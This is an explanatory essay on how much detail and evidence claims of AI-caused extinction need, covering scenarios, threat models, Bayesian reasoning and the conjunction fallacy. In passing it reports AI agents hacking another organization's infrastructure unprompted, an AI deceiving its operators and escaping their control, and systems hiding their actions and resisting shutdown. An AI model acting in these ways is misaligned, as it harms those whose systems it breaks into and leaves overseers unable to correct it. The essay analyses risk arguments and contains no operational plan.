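# "How Exactly Would AI Kill Us?" Scenarios, Detailed Plans and the Standard of Evidence for Existential Risk

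## What skeptics ask for and what they are given

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for more than twenty years. Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that puts it beside pandemics and nuclear war. A scientist at the research organization RAND, who quotes the statement in Scientific American, went on to propose a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Anyone who hears the warning is likely to ask how exactly it would happen. Some of those who give the warning reply with scenarios, some hold that the details do not matter, and some think that nobody should publish them.

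The question reached a very large audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but did not call it fake. Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

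Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure was his own, not the company's. Both men were warning about systems that have not been built yet. Hubinger later described the risk from today's models as low, and Coxon made the same concession in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

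CNN Wire reporters asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, replied that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that someone can prove or disprove it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, said that appealing to an unfathomable superintelligence is acceptable in a debate, but that legislation needs a "chain of physical evidence" with measurable consequences. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the details irrelevant because he thinks an AI that could improve itself without human help would find methods that no human can imagine.

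Coxon wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (Gulf News, *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*).

### The basic terms

People in this dispute often use the same word for different events. Existential risk includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive and permanently lose most of what they could have become. The slang term "doom" is even looser. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that some insiders use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure of more than 10%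 was for the death of every human being within ten years. Because these estimates are for different outcomes, one can't be read as a correction of the other.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and science. Soares sets the bar slightly higher. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* he defines it as an AI better than the best human at every mental task. (Some news reports treat the word as a synonym for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Most researchers use AGI for a system at roughly human level, which would come earlier.)

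An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The standard illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paper clips as possible and it converts the Earth into paper clip factories. The machine harms people because they are in the way or contain useful atoms, not out of ill will.

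Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It need not involve extinction. Hindustan Times describes a fear that researchers call enfeeblement, in which everyone survives but people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer steer their own future, or even understand it.

An AI system can be misaligned without humans losing control of it, and humans could lose control without going extinct, so evidence of misalignment supports claims about loss of control or extinction only with further argument. In an interview for National Public Radio, published by WYSO as *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon cited a recent case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another organization's infrastructure although, he said, nobody had instructed them to. He called it concrete proof that an AI can decide to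 act in a rogue manner. The case is good evidence that working systems can be misaligned, but it bears much less on whether any system could put itself beyond human correction. According to Axios' summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report holds that today's systems cannot do this.

### Five levels of detail

A person who asks "how, exactly?" may want any of several things, as the example of a burglary shows. Suppose a woman warns her neighbor that his house is at risk while he is away, and he asks what she expects to happen. She could reply in at least five ways.

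1. She can make a general claim of danger: an empty house with poor locks attracts thieves, and sooner or later one will get in. The claim has an outcome and a reason. It has no route.
2. She can give a threat model, which is a causal account of who or what could do harm, by which general route and with which capabilities. Here it would be opportunists who look for empty houses, enter on the ground floor and need no special skill. The neighbor can check parts of this, for instance whether such thieves work in the district at all.
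3. She can tell a dated scenario. On the second Saturday in August a thief notices the overflowing mailbox, comes back after dark and leaves with the silver. This is one sequence of events among the many that would end with the silver gone.
4. She can build a quantitative model, with inputs and a rule for combining them. Say that thieves enter 20 of the district's 1,000 houses each year. A typical house then runs a 2% risk per year, and over ten years the risk of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If an alarm halves the yearly rate, the ten-year figure falls to about 10%. The neighbor can dispute the count of 20, or deny that his house is typical, and see how far the answer moves.
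5. She can write an operational plan, a description detailed enough for someone to carry out: this house, this entrance, this hour, these tools. A burglar would find it very useful. The neighbor, who only wants to know whether to buy a better lock, would gain almost nothing from it.

Supplying one of these does not require supplying the ones before it. An insurer can price the risk from the district's records without any story about August, and a vivid story about August may come with no probability. A number alone is also not a model. If the woman had said only "more than 10%", her neighbor would have had a general claim with a percentage attached and no reasoning to argue with.

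Evidence for a claim is also separate from its detail. News of a break-in next door would strengthen her general claim without adding any detail to it. Testability doesn't depend on length either, since a claim can be short and testable or long and untestable. No observation could refute "a thief will get in some day". An August without a break-in would refute the scenario but not the general claim.

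### Who asks for what

Hubinger's contribution is the easiest to misclassify, because a percentage looks like the output of a quantitative model. His post gave no inputs, so it belongs with the general claims. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people will take such a figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has himself given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that such numbers are wild guesses, a "gut feeling". The spread of opinion fits that description. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, as thinking doom a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Without models, the two can't trace their disagreement to a particular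 input and can only compare how worried they are. Someone's level of worry is still information, particularly when that person runs the relevant research team, but it is information about a judgment. The next ten years will hardly test that judgment, because someone who puts extinction at a little over 10% also expects humanity to survive.

Soares's argument has more structure than his remark about details suggests. As the CNN Wire reporters give it, he argues roughly that if escaped AI systems have any goal that more computers would serve, do not care about people and have no reason to maintain a habitat for them, then by default they remake the world into something humans cannot live in. This includes an actor, a motive and a level of capability, which is most of a threat model, but deliberately omits the route. When pressed, he names possible routes, such as robots that build more robots,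 but only as illustrations, so refuting one would not refute the argument. Khlaaf made an objection of this kind when she pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Soares answered that he worries about an AI that would not need existing arsenals.

Coxon moves between the general claim and the threat model, sometimes within one interview. When Scott Detrow, the host of the WYSO broadcast, asked for specifics, Coxon said he could definitely give them, but he listed capabilities rather than a sequence of events: breaking into any device, biological research far beyond present science, and control of every robot at once. He was a little more specific in LBC's *Anthropic whistleblower warns AI disaster could happen 'before close of decade'*, where he named a biological route as the most likely one for a disaster in the next three years. He also told the LBC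 interviewer that a sufficiently smart intelligence would be frightening "irrespective of the precise scenario", which is Soares's position.

Other writers have tried to give the public more. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify and illustrate ways in which all or almost all humans might die, hoping that people who see the possibilities will support prevention. Their classes of event are close to threat models, and their examples are scenarios. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, covers similar ground as a critic of the alarm. He ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and suggests that this order also runs from least to most probable. The first, that people cannot know what a superintelligence would do, is a general claim. The last is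 that AI helps to break human societies from within. It has no more steps than the others, so by "precise" he seems to mean closer to a familiar mechanism.

Most reporters who want a dated scenario turn to *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *AI 2027* describes superintelligent systems that push people to the margins and exterminate them by the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the project, worked on it and on a companion, *AI 2040*. The CNN Wire reporters were unimpressed and wrote that even his most optimistic future ends with machines taking over at "some vague juncture". They found that the most specific scenario available in September still lacked detail about the moment they cared about most.

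More narrative might not have helped them. Khlaaf asks for claims that someone can test, and the CNN Wire story contains a fair example. When Elon Musk says that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years, a listener can ask whether the company has a vehicle, a lander or a base there. Anyone can look for those preconditions today, without a day-by-day story of the voyage or engineering drawings. A threat model of AI can include preconditions too. Axios lists several abilities that systems would first have to improve greatly, including long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, and researchers can test for each of them. A skeptic could fairly reply that a system might pass every such test and still be unable to kill everyone, so the tests would check only the early steps of the argument.

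Some requests for "specifics" are for evidence about the companies rather than an account of how AI would cause extinction. Forlini found Coxon's post vague and without proof, and wanted screenshots, emails, examples of executives who ignored warning signs, and a remedy for legislators to act on. A detailed extinction scenario would not have satisfied her, just as leaked emails would not explain how AI could kill 8.3 billion people. She allowed that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up. Other critics doubt the speakers' motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit.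 More detail cannot settle suspicions about motive. Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares does more to counter them, at least in his own case.

Xing asks for the most. His chain of physical evidence is a threat model with support at every link, and because he insists on measurable consequences, it would need to be closer to a quantitative model, which nobody in the September exchange produced. He cares about the physical links because a design is a long way from a working product, which also requires the right order, conditions and environment. Designs for some weapons have been public for years, but law enforcement and control of supply chains have kept the weapons themselves rare. This is a strong argument against the threat from an AI that only has knowledge, but a weaker one against the threat from an AI that can direct people and laboratories. Larsen and Soares have the second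 kind in mind, although Larsen's support for that step was that he finds it very easy to imagine.

Nobody in the exchange asked for an operational plan. Publishing one would create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. But Xing doubts whether particular physical steps would work, and to remove every such doubt, someone warning of the risk would have to describe those steps in so much detail that the reply became a plan someone could carry out.

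## What a plausible scenario adds to the case for a risk

A scenario is much less detailed than an operational plan, but it would satisfy most people who ask how exactly AI could kill everyone, and they have good reasons to want one. Suppose the neighbor in the earlier example, whom the woman warns about burglars, has an alarm and asks how a thief would get past it. She points out that it covers the doors but not the kitchen window. He now knows that her warning doesn't depend on anything impossible, that he had wrongly assumed the alarm covered the whole house, and which window needs a sensor. He can also check her claim by walking into his kitchen. If she had thought hard and found no way past the alarm, he would have had some reason to relax.

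### What a scenario is good for

Skeptics of AI risk often claim that some step cannot happen, for example because software has no hands or a machine has no reason to harm anybody. One scenario is enough to answer such a claim if nothing known blocks any of its steps. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answers the objection about motive by pointing to people who would build a dangerous AI on purpose, so the machine would need no motive of its own. Yampolskiy thinks this makes denial of the risk scientifically unsound, but that goes too far, because the scenario doesn't address whether a malicious builder could make a machine capable of the damage.

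Writing out the steps also exposes unstated assumptions, and there is some evidence that these are common. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the conclusions and premises from what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two models worked independently and a third reconciled their results. Of the 1,943 conclusions extracted, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims implicit.

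The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. About two thirds of the roots concerned causes or forecasts. Only 19% concerned present or past facts, and 11% values. A scenario is a series of causal claims and forecasts, so it puts in writing the part of the argument where the two sides differ most. (There are limits to this evidence. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but the unstated premises are reconstructions that assume each speaker was being coherent, and all the speakers came from one podcast.)

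Scenarios also help defenders decide where to act. Some people who take AI risk seriously complain that their own side neglects this. When a critic explains why a proposed route would fail, they say, the proposer replies that the critic is missing the point and a new route is proposed, so nobody learns which routes are easiest. Even if there are very many ways for everyone to die, some must be easier than others, and people with limited money and time would do well to start with the easiest. Scenarios can also help them separate threats that are plausible with today's systems, and so need action now, from those that depend on better systems and need monitoring.

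A scenario can show defenders a step to block, but a superintelligence blocked on one route would presumably look for another. Defenders therefore gain most from blocking steps that many scenarios share, and one scenario alone can't show which steps those are.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives another reason to prefer scenarios to bare percentages. He dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices people can still make, and he has heard employees of AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices didn't matter. A scenario includes points where people could have acted differently.

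### The demand for a testable hypothesis

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known demand for falsifiable claims. On June 6, 2023, his venture capital firm, a16z, published his essay on why AI will save the world, which Guzman (2023) covers in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen called the position of those who fear extinction non-scientific. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the only reply he got was that he couldn't prove it won't happen. Khlaaf made much the same demand three years later.

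Most of this criticism has appeared in popular essays. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications develop the skeptics' position rigorously, and sets out to restate the popular arguments as premises and conclusions. Taking Andreessen's questions seriously therefore doesn't mean choosing a weak version of the skeptics' case.

These are fair questions, though nobody can answer the first by running the experiment. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that people should not test the extinction hypothesis empirically unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires somebody to build a powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one. A scenario offers a way around this because it divides the outcome into steps, most of which stop well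 short of extinction. If researchers tested new systems for years and never found an ability that the scenario needs, that would count against the scenario. Finding the ability would be a sign of the danger zone Andreessen asked about.

His question about the danger zone is the most useful of the set. People who warn of the risk can answer it by naming something that would look different if they were right, and nobody has to prove or disprove the whole story in advance.

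Koçak and colleagues, for example, compared Yann LeCun's reassurances on the podcast with Yampolskiy's pessimism and traced the difference to a few questions. Will capabilities grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace? Could well-behaved AI systems contain a rogue one? Does the long history of countermeasures to new technologies apply where there is no second chance? Researchers can track how capabilities grow from one generation of systems to the next and study small-scale contests between AI systems. The question about second chances is harder, because a record of recoverable accidents provides little evidence about an unrecoverable one.

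They also reconstructed Andreessen's reasoning, using his podcast interview rather than the essay. In their version, he argues that claims without a testable hypothesis are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He adds that the feared machine is a contradiction, since it is supposed to be smart enough to destroy the world but limited enough for a bug or a blindly followed rule to derail it. They compared this with the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's coauthor, who told Fridman that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators and escape their control.

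The comparison left two root disagreements, over whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether the escape Yudkowsky describes is coherent. The researchers conclude that the pair disagree partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence".

Yudkowsky's scenario goes about halfway toward meeting the demand for a testable claim. It names an ability that somebody could look for, but looking for it would test only the scenario's early steps. Andreessen's point about extraordinary claims is separate. It concerns how improbable the claim was to begin with, and a very improbable claim can still be fully testable.

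In the a16z essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. If he is right, no observation could count for or against the idea, and there is no point in asking for a test. If the idea is testable, so is his assurance that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology". The break-in by OpenAI's agents that Coxon cited counts against that assurance, even if it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of control.

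Not every scenario can answer a skeptic, as an example from Kovarik and colleagues shows. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon because she has pointed it straight there. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A crude model that gets many things wrong could settle the dispute, but it has to let the Moon move, so even a careful drawing with a fixed Moon is useless. The researchers use the same reasoning to set conditions for any model of AI and extinction. For instance, a model in which the AI simply chooses between actions labeled "help" and "harm" can't be informative, because the worry is that nobody can specify harm so neatly.

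Their test also applies to scenarios. If a skeptic argues that people would notice the danger and fight back, even a hundred-page scenario doesn't rebut this argument unless it includes that reaction and explains why it fails.

### Plausible is weaker than probable

A scenario that passes all these checks is plausible, meaning that it is consistent with what is known and nothing clearly blocks any step. It may still be very improbable. A particular lottery ticket could plausibly win, for example, even though the chance may be one in many millions.

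People who write scenarios for companies and governments have argued for decades over the distinction between plausibility and probability. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for the distant future. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013), which distinguishes plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability, considers a scenario plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence that it is "occurrable", and tries out this standard on scenarios for the city of Phoenix. The standard is modest, since meeting it takes some evidence that the thing could occur but none about how often such things do.

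Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, looks to the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle for a theory of scenario planning. Shackle graded outcomes by how surprised a person would be if they happened. Ten rival futures can all be entirely unsurprising at once, and adding an eleventh doesn't make the others more surprising. Their probabilities, however, can't add up to more than 100%, so raising one means lowering another. Someone who has read ten plausible accounts of an AI catastrophe has therefore learned that it could happen in several ways, but not how probable any of them is.

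Scenario planners disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) describes both positions. One is that managers should treat all their scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. The other allows probabilities if they are openly Bayesian, meaning here that they include assumptions, imagination and expert judgment as well as trends. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) goes further and suggests that some distinctions the field has accepted for decades are unproductive.

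Whether an AI scenario needs a probability depends on what it is used for. A company preparing for a range of futures can often do without probabilities, because it can afford a cheap precaution against each one. A legislator considering whether to halt a technology that many people want needs some idea of how likely the harm is, because a halt would mean giving up a lot. Nielsen, who believes the risk is real, warns that a plausible story is not necessarily a compelling one. He finds the current arguments on both sides weak, and attributes this more to the difficulty of the problem than to the quality of the work.

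### The existence of a scenario as evidence

A plausible scenario has no probability attached, but finding one can change the probability of the risk. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true divided by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false.

The figures in the following example are invented, and only illustrate the reasoning. Call a risk "real" if at least one route to the disaster would in fact work, and suppose that before anyone looks, the chance of this is 10%. Competent people then search for a plausible route. They find one with probability 0.8 if the risk is real. If it is not real they still find one with probability 0.3, because a route can look open when something that nobody has thought of blocks it. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. After a successful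 search, the probability that the risk is real is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%.

After a search that finds nothing it is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.65 ≈ 3%.

Now suppose that the searchers keep three quarters of the routes they find secret because they fear somebody might use them. The public then sees a route with probability 0.2 if the risk is real and 0.075 if it is not. Suppose also that there are 2,000 possible risks, of which 200 are real.

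| What people learn | Real risks | Risks that are not real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds a route | 160 | 540 | 23% |
| The search finds none | 40 | 1,260 | 3% |
| Searchers publish a route (three quarters withheld) | 40 | 135 | 23% |
| Searchers publish nothing (three quarters withheld) | 160 | 1,665 | 9% |

None of these percentages is a probability of extinction. In the example, a risk is real if some route would work. Extinction would still require someone to build the AI and the AI to take such a route.

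A plausible scenario moderately strengthens the case for the risk. In the example, it raises the probability from 10% to 23%, so the risk is still more likely to be unreal than real. But if finding a scenario raises the probability, failing to find one must lower it, because the two results, weighted by how likely each is, have to average out to the original 10%. So anyone who dismisses a failed search on the ground that the details don't matter can't count a successful one as evidence.

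"Nobody has told me how" would be a good argument for skeptics if competent people had searched for a route and would have published whatever they found. If they would withhold most of it, their silence lowers the probability of the risk only from 10% to about 9%. A half-hearted search has a similar effect. If it would find a route with probability 0.2 when the risk is real and 0.1 when it isn't, finding nothing also lowers the probability from 10% to about 9%. Kovarik and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility. They suspect that any model complex enough to be informative may be too hard to analyze, so the underlying dynamics could be invisible to current science whether or not the risk is real. In that case the likelihood ratio is 1, and the lack of a formal demonstration doesn't change the probability at all.

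Withheld routes don't help those who warn of a risk either, because the public would also hear of no route for most unreal risks (1,665 in the table).

The table generously assumes that searchers withhold good and bad routes at the same rate. Suppose they withhold 90% of what they find when the risk is real but only half when it is not, because unworkable routes seem harmless. Then they publish 16 routes for real risks and 270 for the others. A published route lowers the probability that the risk is real to under 6%, while the absence of one raises it slightly, to about 11%. The difference is unlikely to be this clear in practice, since people who could distinguish workable routes from unworkable ones so reliably would hardly need the exercise. But a skeptic who finds every published scenario unconvincing should allow for the possibility that convincing ones are less likely to be published.

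The figure that matters most is the 0.3, the rate at which people find plausible routes for risks that are not real. If it were 0.75, finding a route would raise the probability only from 10% to about 11%. If it were 0.05, the same route would raise it to 64%. So a skeptic who thinks that anyone with some imagination can invent an AI catastrophe should give little weight to a plausible scenario. This objection is serious, but it would be stronger with a rough estimate of how often people invent equally good routes to disasters that turn out to be impossible.

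Nielsen grew up in a period of alarm about overpopulation, acid rain, the ozone hole and nuclear war, and he noticed in his twenties that many of the direst predictions had not come true. Urbanization, birth control and better food production mostly averted the predicted population crisis, although many people in the 1970s had seen no way out of it. He concludes that people easily confuse "I and my friends don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". A writer of AI scenarios can make the same mistake at every step of the story. Governments largely dealt with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol, however, so the fact that the worst never came does not make it a false alarm. Anyone who wants to estimate the 0.3 from history has to separate the disasters that could never have happened from those that people prevented, which is often difficult.

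Both sides can lower the rate at which false routes pass as plausible by asking biologists, engineers and security specialists to look for a blocked step in each one. Plausible routes are easy to produce if the only test is whether a lay reader notices anything wrong. Far fewer false routes will survive the specialists' search, so a route that survives it is stronger evidence. Xing's insistence on physical links helps with this search, even for people who think his conclusion is mistaken.

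Each additional scenario tends to add less evidence than it would if it were independent, because the same few writers tend to produce them, and these writers have done the same reading and have the same gaps in their knowledge. If they have all overlooked one obstacle, it may block every scenario. Treating three scenarios as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, would raise the estimated probability of the risk from 10% to 68%, which would overstate their combined weight.

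Refuting a scenario is similarly limited as evidence against the risk. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that every doomsday scenario is a long series of if-then steps and that a failure at any of them would "negate the apocalypse". Such a failure would rule out only that scenario. In the example, the probability drops to 3% when a competent search finds nothing, and refuting one candidate doesn't complete the search. Yampolskiy himself thinks there are infinitely many pathways to a dangerous AI, and he criticizes skeptics who find a weakness in one and dismiss the rest. But if those who warn of the risk can easily replace every refuted pathway with a new one, the skeptic is right that the next one is weak evidence as well.

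## Why added detail makes a scenario more convincing and less probable

Shermer's complaint about long series of if-then steps is mathematically correct, at least for any one story. A story is true only if every part of it is true. Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone, because every future that contains both also contains each. Adding a step to a story therefore can't make it more probable, and nearly always makes it less so.

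A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%. A reader could still find every step in either story plausible.

But much of a detailed story's improbability is unrelated to the size of the danger. In the burglary example, the neighbor had an 18% risk of a break-in over ten years. The dated story about August was thousands of times less likely, but the better lock was still just as useful. A long, dated story such as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, whether the danger is large or small, so the objection "It won't happen like that" is nearly always true but says very little about the risk.

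### What detail does to belief

Readers tend to think added detail makes a scenario more probable, when it actually makes it less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a sketch of a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had marched against nuclear power and cared about social justice. The great majority thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Without the sketch, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule, that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Being a feminist fitted the sketch, and people apparently judged that fit instead of the probability.

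The same paper covers forecasts. In April 1982 the researchers asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia how likely various events were in 1983. Half of them judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and the flood together. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that range from hundredths of a percent to 50%.)

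Three months later, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test with 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The averages were 0.14% and 0.47%, so the two events together were rated more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. For a 30% drop in American oil consumption the figure was 0.22%, against 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines such a drop thinks of high prices anyway.

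Each forecaster in the Istanbul study saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. As Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, this also means nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". He advises anyone with a favorite futurist to count the details in that person's predictions.

Details that suggest a cause are especially persuasive. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of students picked the second answer. Only 29% did when the man over 55 was someone unrelated, so the causal link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first, higher figure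 raises their estimate of the second. Motives have the same effect. Students thought it more likely that a businessman under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. The effect was strongest for motives that were reasonable but not obvious. AI scenarios include this kind of detail when they explain why a machine with no malice would still want people out of the way.

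Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. But they think scenarios can badly mislead people who use them as the main way to assess probability. To illustrate the appeal of added detail, they quote Pooh-Bah, a character in *The Mikado*, on lending "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

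There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these results to criticize people who warn about AI. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's program but much less for his attempt to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman themselves also report that some ways of asking the question reduce the error. Someone judging an AI scenario can likewise ask in how many of 100 futures where companies build such a system it seeks power, and in how many of those nobody stops it.

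The other reason is that the Istanbul figures can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. The longer question gave forecasters who had never thought of Poland a plausible cause to consider, so they could reasonably give a higher figure than colleagues who hadn't thought of it and saw only the shorter question. In that case, the 0.14% would be too low.

### Lists have the same effect as stories

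Tversky and Derek Koehler developed this possibility into support theory in 1994. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and a description that names the parts of an event usually brings more of its causes to mind. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the same event in separate parts and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart disease and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

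A person asked for the probability of "extinction caused by AI" will therefore probably give a lower figure than one who estimates each route on a list and adds up the answers. Support theory doesn't establish which figure is closer to the truth, since people may overlook real causes when asked the general question and may overestimate every item when given the list.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then worked through scenarios that could lead to each. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities had to add up to 1. After the exercises, the specialists' estimates added up to more than 1, so at least some of them were too high. Imagining a way to reach each future had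 made it easier to believe, and the specialists had not lowered their other estimates to compensate. The open-minded experts, who otherwise tended to forecast better, were the most prone to this.

Anyone who has just read several accounts of an AI catastrophe can run the same check on themselves. They can read an equal number of accounts in which people keep control, written with equal care, and then see whether their probabilities for the two outcomes add up to more than 100%.

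### Many routes to one outcome

Adding detail lowers the probability of a single scenario, but a disaster can happen in many ways. A disjunctive claim needs only one of its parts to be true, so adding parts can raise its probability but never lower it. Suppose there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. (Adding the ten probabilities would give 50%, which is too high because it counts some futures more than once.) A skeptic could correctly judge each route very unlikely and still badly underestimate the total.

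Tversky and Kahneman give a reason to expect this mistake. They argue that people who judge by scenarios think an outcome reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If an AI catastrophe would be a failure of that kind, the demand for one convincing story may make it seem less likely than it is.

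In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala observes that most discussion follows a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. He accepts that this could happen but warns against focusing too much on any one scenario. In the chapter itself, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a major one, which would only let it endanger human society. Showing that no AI could dominate the world would therefore rule out only part of the danger. Sotala also lists different ways in which an AI might become dangerously capable or acquire autonomy, different points at which it might turn against people, and scenarios with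 one AI or several. He thinks that some of the crucial capabilities could appear well before superintelligence.

A catastrophe can be much more likely than any single story of how it happens, because the alternatives multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe needs three things to happen, and that each can happen in three independent ways with a 30% chance apiece. A story that picks one way for each has a probability of 0.3³, or under 3%, but there are 27 such stories. The chance that at least one of the three ways works for a given requirement is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, so the chance that all three requirements are met is 0.657³, or about 28%. This risk is partly conjunctive, because all three requirements must be met, and partly disjunctive, because each can be met in several ways. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* likewise treats purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive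 models as simplifications, and gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold or if a third one does.

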